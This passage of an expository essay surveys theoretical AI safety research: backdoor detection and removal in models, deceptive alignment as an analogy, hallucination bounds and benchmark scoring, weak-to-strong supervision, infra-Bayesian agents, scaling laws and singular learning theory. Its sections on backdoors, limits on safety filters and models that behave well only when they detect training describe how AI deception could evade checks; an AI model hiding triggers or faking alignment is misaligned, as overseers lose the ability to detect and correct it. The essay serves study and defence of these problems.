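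The defender uses random examples to learn what the function would answer without the backdoor. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a million. The defender collects 250,000 random inputs with the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. The chance that the sample contains any altered answer is at most 22%. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.4% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's answer. The overall error is then at most about 1%.

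This exact method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that any efficiently PAC learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a defender with realistic computing power can defend it. The reverse is false, though their counterexample is contrived. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that attackers can scramble programs as thoroughly as most cryptographers believe is possible. UK AISI considers finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable to be a central open problem.

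A defence for decision trees can avoid learning altogether. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k tests to reach covers one input in 2^k. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the altered tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. At most one input in 2^40 can do so, which means at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more tests deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the altered tree, so the defender can detect the trigger just by counting the tests.

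Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses information about how the model reached its answer. Backdoors interested them as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because the trigger in their game is random and nothing makes it random when deception emerges from training. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying for this problem, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might work better if it could identify the part of the model that checks whether it is in training, but they had few examples of such defences.

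### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, which they compare to washing your hands, since that removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs x + y. The user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Each input looks random, so all three results are right about 61% of the time, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when it computes the sum directly. The majority answer over a hundred or so attempts is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one chosen input gains nothing, because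 the user almost never runs the program on that input.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such methods work for machine learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't have to trust the model or see its weights. The attacker can choose which input to corrupt, unlike in ARC's game.

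However, the defender has to know something about the truth, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every source of data. Addition has a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others, but nobody has found such a rule for most of what people ask a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

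### Are these results only about artificial cases?

One objection is that the hardness results concern models that nobody would produce except to prove a theorem. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the scrambled circuits in their impossibility proof. The best evidence for the objection is Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Most backdoor attacks on language models in the research literature work by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko proved that an attacker who relies only on those labels can't get cryptographic protection. If training can pick up the hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails.

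Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacked models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but a real defender may have none. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. Its examples were good enough for simple rules, but most attempts to reconstruct the most complicated rule failed. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness in training, and an outside company that builds a model for a bank can do both.

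How much the worst case matters therefore depends on who trained the model. The worst case is the right standard against a skilled and dishonest developer, as it is in encryption. The 2022 theorems show that a customer can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model, however many tests they run, and that for some networks inspecting the weights doesn't help either. Goldwasser and other cryptographers have since proved a related limit for safety filters. Under cryptographic assumptions, for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

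In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered whether customers who can't rely on tests could ask the developer to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. This would take far more computation than training alone, and the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. The approach works best when the customer already knows how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers. A bank that also needs the developer's expertise would have no agreed procedure to check.

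The theorems are weaker evidence about models that become deceptive by accident, because no one was trying to hide anything. Trained networks are still hard to read, and Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce some less formal kind of scrambling. But an honest developer can record the training process, as ARC hopes to do for its estimators. In ARC's impossibility proof, a defender who knew the secret used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger, so Christiano and colleagues want researchers to study versions of the game in which the defender learns how the model was made.

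## What has learning theory proved about hallucination, weak supervision and safe learning?

Learning theorists have proved that ordinary training causes language models to produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, even when every training document is true. They have also studied when a strong model can outperform the weak supervisor that trains it, and how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for it to model. Of these results, only those on hallucination have a visible counterpart in how people test commercial models.

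### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust it to be useful and truthful (post-training). Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Santosh Vempala studied pretraining in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements at about the rate at which facts appear exactly once in its training data. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

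The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts by any rule. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of observations seen exactly once. So about 20% of future mentions will be of people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated model gives dates for these people about as often as real writers do, but it has to guess among 365 days, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

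Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with 99% probability for a training set of n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible false ones) − 7/√n

For statements about who ate what, where and when, the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so the third term is close to zero. But for birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 0.82 and the bound falls below zero. Proving the 20% figure therefore requires a sharper theorem.

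### Writing is harder than checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supplied one by turning text generation into a problem that learning theorists already understood. A classifier sees a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from real text and half of them random errors, and has to say which are valid. Any language model can do this job. It accepts a statement if it would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, then

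rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, although the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generated text as to the misclassification rate. If it rejects true statements, the argument relies on calibration, meaning that the model gives its low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. The true statements among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, and errors make up the rest.

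Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If a model put too much total probability on the statements it favours, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce its training loss, so training tends to remove that excess.

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid statement, so it holds even if the training data contain many such answers. For birthdays, the new bound subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the share of facts seen once, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, each term is about half a percentage point, so a calibrated model must get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the estimate is nearly exact.

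The same reduction explains errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, a design common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", it has only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models process tokens instead of letters, and DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

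The theory fits less well with one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, in which models invent references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise real publications, so their titles usually appear many times in training data, and the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles poorly compared with a database, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

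They also did not prove that hallucination is inevitable, despite the first paper's title. A program that had a list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models, and post-training can in principle remove the errors.

### A penalty for guessing

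Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark grading for the errors that remain after post-training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores highest by always guessing. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty.

They proposed telling the model a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability c then expects to score

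c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.6 points if it answers at a target of 0.5 and −1 point if it answers at 0.9, so it should answer in the first case and decline in the second. Examiners have long used penalties for wrong answers. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

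In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues gave each model 4,326 factual questions and tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the precaution.

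When the questions stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The comparison at zero penalty is less informative, because the models never declined and used their two attempts to pick the better answer. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated the penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough, and developers would have to train models to respond to it.

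Stating a threshold also makes the test less realistic, as the article acknowledges, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to be cautious only when it is given a threshold.

### What the leaderboards adopted

Two months after the preprint, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a test that penalises wrong guesses. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The company's main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, now includes the results. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the total weight and avoiding guesses 5%.

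The "hallucination rate" in this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 models had much lower rates, 4% for Argon and 11% for the newer Carbon, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026).

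Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, answers 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly and declines 164, so more than a quarter of the answers it gives are false. The second, with a rate of 11%, answers only 44 wrongly, or about 7% of the answers it gives. The models cannot search the web in this test, and users may see fewer errors when a model can.

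Even at a weight of 5%, cutting the rate from 59% to 11% without losing accuracy would add 2.4 points to a model's index score, more than the one- or two-point lead that put Gemini 4 Carbon in first place in October. The two parts of the score also combine sensibly. If a model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, an extra guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.5.

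Most of the index still uses the old pass-or-fail scoring, though. One such test, a set of difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, has twice the weight of the hallucination rate. In a separate index for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis uses a multiple-choice version of the same exam with an option to decline, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. The benchmarks now include part of the proposal, but there is no evidence that the theorems caused the change. OpenAI, where Kalai worked on the problem, still sells models that usually guess when they don't know.

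### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model that declines to answer when unsure is easier to supervise, but people must still train it on tasks they are bad at judging. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this problem, with GPT-2 in place of the human and GPT-4 as the more capable system. They trained GPT-2 on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 only on those labels, mistakes included. On a range of tasks, GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 but worse than when it was trained on correct labels. The researchers called GPT-4's improvement over GPT-2 weak-to-strong generalisation.

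Theorists at Stanford and Microsoft Research soon offered an explanation. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suppose that the strong model has a better internal representation of the data, which it acquired in pretraining. Fine-tuning then only has to find a simple function of that representation. Their main theorem bounds the strong model's error, measured as an average squared distance from the truth:

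error of strong model ≤ error of weak model − misfit

The misfit is the distance between the strong model's predictions and the weak model's labels after the strong model has fitted those labels as closely as it can. It measures the weak model's mistakes that the strong model could not reproduce.

Suppose four essays all deserve a grade of 10, and the weak grader gives them 8, 10, 12 and 14. Its average squared error is 6. The strong model represents the essays as equally good, so it has to give them all the same grade, and the closest fit to the weak grades is their average, 11. Its average squared misfit with the weak grades is 5, and its own squared error is 1, which equals the weak grader's error minus the misfit. If the weak grader had given all four essays 14, the strong model would have copied that grade, so the misfit and the gain would both have been zero.

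The proof uses a form of Pythagoras's theorem. The strong model's answer is the point in its set of possible functions nearest to the weak model's labels, and the truth is another point in the set. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, the lines from the strong model's answer to the weak labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the weak labels to the strong model's answer plus the squared distance from that answer to the truth.

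Convexity holds if developers train only the network's last linear layer, as they often do, but not in general if they adjust the whole network. The theorem also requires the truth to be one of the functions the strong model can reach. Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption and allow for limited data, which adds error terms. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain was almost equal to the misfit.

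A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, which makes the result attractive for supervising work that people can't check. But the developer can't confirm the assumptions in the same way. The strong model may differ from its supervisor because it is more accurate or because it has learned the wrong task, and measuring the misfit doesn't distinguish between the two.

In the essay example, the strong model will tend to average out people's scattered mistakes if they follow no pattern it can represent, but if people consistently reward flattery, a capable model can easily represent that pattern and will learn it. A more flexible strong model can copy more of its supervisor's mistakes, so greater ability does not guarantee a larger gain.

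Language models output probabilities, which are not usually scored with squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to other measures, but its method for classification reverses the normal training objective. Training normally penalizes the strong model for giving little probability to labels that are likely under the weak model, whereas the reversed objective penalizes it for giving probability to labels that are unlikely under the weak model. According to the paper, the inequality does not guarantee a significant gain from any particular weak model, and a better loss does not necessarily mean better accuracy.

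Charikar and colleagues suggest that developers could use these results to choose between weak supervisors by comparing each one's error minus its misfit. Measuring a supervisor's error requires some correct labels. UK AISI still lists weak-to-strong generalisation among the methods that need more theoretical and experimental evidence. The theorems assume that the strong model fits the labels it receives, so they do not cover a model whose goals lead it to fit them badly.

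### Kosoy's agenda: a world too large to model

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy has a more ambitious aim, a mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that an AI system will learn to act well. Standard theory gives regret bounds for many kinds of learner, but these often assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world correctly. For instance, a Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it on evidence. If no hypothesis is true, the usual guarantee no longer holds. Real agents face this problem because the world contains people, other AI systems and the agent's own computer, and is far too complicated for the agent to simulate.

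In a game of 1,000 coin tosses, a learner may bet a dollar on either side before each toss, or pass. Every even-numbered toss comes up heads, and the odd-numbered ones follow no rule that the learner can represent. The learner can win 500 dollars by betting on heads in the even tosses and passing on the rest. But a Bayesian whose hypotheses all give definite odds for the odd tosses will bet on those too whenever the odds look favourable. An opponent who can predict those bets could make each of them lose, and might take back up to the full 500 dollars.

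Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing an alternative in 2020, which they call infra-Bayesianism. In it, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which the even tosses come up heads, whatever happens on the odd ones. The agent judges each course of action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the one for which this is highest. In this example, it bets on the even tosses and doesn't bet on the odd ones. The learner may consider many such sets, and its guarantee requires only one of them to contain the truth, which is a much weaker requirement than having an exact model. Statisticians and philosophers had studied such sets for decades as "imprecise probability", and Kosoy's contribution is to build a theory of learning on them.

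She proved regret bounds for a basic case in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner picks one of several arms in every round and receives a reward. Ordinarily each arm has one fixed, unknown distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version each arm a has an unknown set of distributions K(a), and an opponent may choose a different one from the set each time. Regret after T rounds is then

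R_T = T × max_a min_{μ ∈ K(a)} E_μ[reward] − (expected total reward)

Suppose one arm pays 40 to 90 cents on average, depending on the opponent's choice, and another pays 50 to 60. The second has the better guarantee, 50 cents, so over 10,000 rounds the learner should earn about 5,000 dollars. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but evaluates each one by its worst case. Its regret grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, and more slowly if one arm's guarantee is clearly the best. She also proved lower bounds showing that some of the regret's dependence on the problem's difficulty is unavoidable.

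The guarantee is deliberately cautious. If the opponent were harmless and the first arm always paid 90 cents, a learner that stayed with the second arm would have no regret by this definition, even though it missed out on at least $3,000.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to agents whose actions change the situation they are in. One type of hypothesis it covers specifies one recommended action for each state and gives only a lower bound on the sum of the reward and a score for the next state, with no prediction about other actions. An agent could so learn something useful from a hypothesis that describes only a small part of the world. The bounds concern how many rounds the agent needs and leave open how to compute its decisions efficiently.

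### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Irreversible mistakes are a separate problem, which sets of distributions do not solve. An agent can have low total regret even if it takes one disastrous action, such as wiping a hospital's records, and the ordinary definition of regret also ignores the lasting effects. Suppose the agent wipes the records in the first round and every action has a loss of 1 from then on. The definition compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, using the losses that followed the agent's mistake. That fixed action therefore also has a loss of 1 in each later round, so the agent's regret is at most 1.

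A stricter definition of regret compares the agent with one that acted differently from the start, but no learner can then guarantee low regret in general. Suppose one of two buttons causes permanent ruin, the other brings a steady benefit, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. Whatever strategy it uses to choose, its first press has at least a 50% chance of causing ruin in some possible world. If it never presses either button, it gives up the benefit forever. In both cases, its regret grows in proportion to time.

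Most theorists avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can always recover or that the world resets, as it does after each round of Kosoy's bandit problem. In 2019 she proved a regret bound without such an assumption by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid ruin. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. UK AISI asks for related results on AI systems that decline tasks when they have low confidence. It wants a method that lets them decline unsafe tasks while their overseers still learn enough and total regret stays bounded. It also suggests applying the corrections of online training to a system's proposed actions before the system carries them out.

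This agenda is further from practice than the other work described here. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents outperform standard methods, but on the criterion they are built to optimise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, supported the work on the 2025 bounds. UK AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for leading models, and asks for a language of hypotheses in which an agent can plan in polynomial time. An agent with such a language would still need an adequate source of reward, which Christiano found missing in 2021.

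## What did physicists bring to the study of training?

Kosoy's theory starts with an idealised agent, but most of the physicists who went into AI started with real neural networks. They measured what happened during training and looked for simple rules in the results. Some, like Mike Winer at ARC, try to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, but physicists have had their largest influence on the study of training.

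### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan wrote his physics thesis on holography and was a professor at Johns Hopkins when he joined OpenAI in 2019, according to LabIndex's *Jared Kaplan*. The next year he, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and seven colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. McCandlish and Amodei had also trained as physicists, and all three co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

The team trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, in this case the error in predicting the next token of a text. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

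L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the model grows from one million to ten million or from 100 million to a billion. Similar formulas held for data and computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. A network's depth and width made little difference when the total number of parameters was fixed.

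Physicists know this pattern well. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, its magnetisation follows a power law, and chemically different materials can share the same exponent. Physicists call this universality, and Kaplan used the same idea when he called scaling laws "precise and highly universal" in a talk abstract posted by UW–Madison Physics. In *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, Buteau quotes him as saying that physicists learn to look at the big picture and ask "really dumb things". One such question is how much better a model gets when it is ten times larger. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, Roberts, another theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI, believes that people can understand deep networks at the level of the whole system.

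In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the original fits with a single formula for parameters and training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25. By this formula, Gopher's shortage of data added five times as much loss as its shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests.

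Under the 2020 fits, a compute budget ten times larger called for 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which did not match the length of each run. The search for a few governing variables had worked, but the exponents were less universal than they first seemed because they depended on how the models were trained.

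Researchers still disagree about where the exponents come from. Sharma and Kaplan proposed one explanation in 2022. In their account, the data vary in d independent ways, and a network with N parameters divides this space into about N regions and fits a flat surface in each. The width of a region then shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error within a region grows with the square of its width, and a squared-error loss grows with the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would mean that language varies in about 53 independent ways. UK AISI lists this idea alongside others, including one based on how often different patterns occur in the data, but says that the field still lacks a mechanistic explanation.

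### Did scaling laws help capabilities more than safety?

Scaling laws let a company train a series of small models and use their losses to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. In his abstract, Kaplan credits this way of thinking with leading to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes the belief that scale would bring intelligence as very unpopular. If so, the 2020 paper probably made some investment happen sooner.

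Kaplan has said that fundamental questions about intelligence drew him to AI. Anthropic argued in 2023 that fast, predictable progress is a reason to start safety research early, and that researchers need large models to study because some dangers may not appear in small ones. Anyone who took the curves seriously in 2020 had several years' warning, but the curves also gave competitors a reason to build larger models as quickly as they could.

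A forecast of the loss also doesn't predict which skills a model will acquire or when, so it is a poor guide to particular dangers. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) tracked simple tasks in four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Skills appeared in a very similar order across models (an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs), and models usually learned tasks that combine several skills after learning the component skills. A safety team would like such a timetable for deception, but the tasks in this study covered areas such as logic, mathematics and changing the form of a word. The charge looks mostly right so far, because developers could immediately use scaling laws to plan larger models, while the benefit to safety depended on what people did with the warning.

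### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain which of the many solutions that fit the training data a learner will prefer. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry and quantities from statistical physics, long before anyone applied it to alignment. Its main advocates in alignment also come from mathematics and physics. Murfet worked on algebraic geometry and logic, while Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics, according to Timaeus. The organisation has since merged into Resolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

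In this theory, a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are the possible parameter settings. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy of a small region around a solution w*, which is minus the logarithm of the region's probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at w*, and log is the natural logarithm. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises complexity, which the local learning coefficient λ measures.

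To define λ, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Then

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes this as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that is half again closer to the truth.

Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is w². The settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range to 0.707 of its width, which is 2^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks only to 0.841 of its width, or 2^(−1/4), so λ is 1/4. This valley is flatter at the bottom, so w need not be set as precisely. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so the complexity terms, λ log n, are about 6.9 and 3.5. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the flatter one is about 32 times as probable, ignoring the smaller terms.

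In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the data determine every parameter and λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights cancel out, which makes λ smaller. If the loss is (u + v)², for example, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

The formula also predicts that a learner can switch solutions suddenly as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B but a λ that is 10 lower. A is more probable as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. After that, B's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. Physicists would call this a phase transition, like water freezing when the free energy of ice falls below that of liquid water.

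Real loss functions are far more complicated than w⁴. To handle them, Watanabe used the resolution of singularities theorem, which lets mathematicians change coordinates near a singular point so that the loss becomes a simple product of powers. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Resolution took its name partly from this theorem.

Nobody can carry out that calculation for a large language model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start from the trained weights, run gradient descent with added random noise while pulling the weights back towards their starting point, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is nβ times this rise, where β controls how far the samples spread. When the loss is w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct.

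### Stages of training and susceptibilities

Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and used its turning points to divide the run into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later the parts of an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The changes in λ corresponded to changes in what the network computed, some of which were hard to see in the loss curve. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends these tools to agents that learn from rewards.

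Alignment researchers would like to steer such changes, and for this Timaeus borrowed another quantity from physics. The susceptibility of a magnet is how much its magnetisation responds to a small external field. For a network, the "field" is a small change in the training data, and the response is a change in some average over the parameter settings near the trained one. If φ is a quantity the researchers care about and ℓ_z is the loss on training example z, the susceptibility is

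χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

Physicists use the same kind of identity when they use a material's random fluctuations at rest to predict how it will respond to a push. Suppose φ is the loss on a difficult test, and nearby settings that do well on example z also tend to do well on the test. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so giving z more weight in training should lower the loss on the test. Researchers can estimate this effect for every training example from a single set of samples, without retraining the model for each one.

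Wang and Murfet call the reverse procedure patterning. They choose the desired change, then solve for the weights on the training data that should produce it. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit by giving more or less weight to tokens associated with it.

Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly matched brackets, using only examples on which two rules give the same answer. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. A closing bracket followed by an opening one passes the second test but fails the first. Training loss can't show which rule a model has learned, just as Christiano warned that good training results may not reveal a model's goal. Wang and Murfet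 used susceptibilities to find training sequences that would raise the λ of the unwanted solution. They then changed the mix of training data accordingly and retrained, which shifted the share of models that learned each rule.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to a practical problem in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). Reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF, often rate long, heavily formatted answers above correct ones. The researchers tried to remove this bias from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs of answers. They measured how each pair affected the loss on a benchmark called RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model.

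RM-Bench's hard questions pair a plain correct answer with a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on them rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The gain was 36 percentage points for chat but only 0.3 for code. On easy questions, where the correct answer is also the fancier one, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The drop on easy questions was intended, because the aim was to stop the model from relying on style.

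As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy questions that tested prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues examined the weights and traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. These pairs train a model not to refuse needlessly, but they also reward the longer answer, so the procedure had tended to counteract them. A further experiment confirmed this explanation. A finer target then raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points and accuracy on hard questions by 10.2 points.

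The result is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues built the target from RM-Bench, the same benchmark on which they report the main improvement. On RewardBench 2, a second benchmark that they consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first target and 4.3 with the finer one. A rival method that suppresses formatting features inside the network had improved another model by 13.2 points on hard questions, so patterning isn't clearly better on this task. Patterning's advantage is that researchers can inspect the weight on each training pair to find out why something went wrong.

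By late 2026, the largest models for which researchers had estimated these quantities were a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia language model and this 9-billion-parameter reward model. Leading commercial models are much larger. But Wang and colleagues used the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to retrain versions of Gemma with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and both became less biased. The weights helped less with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

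### Belief states at Simplex

Researchers can more easily work out how to influence a network if they know what structure to expect inside it. Simplex, a research organisation founded by the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai, tries to work out what that structure should be using computational mechanics. This branch of physics studies how much an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future.

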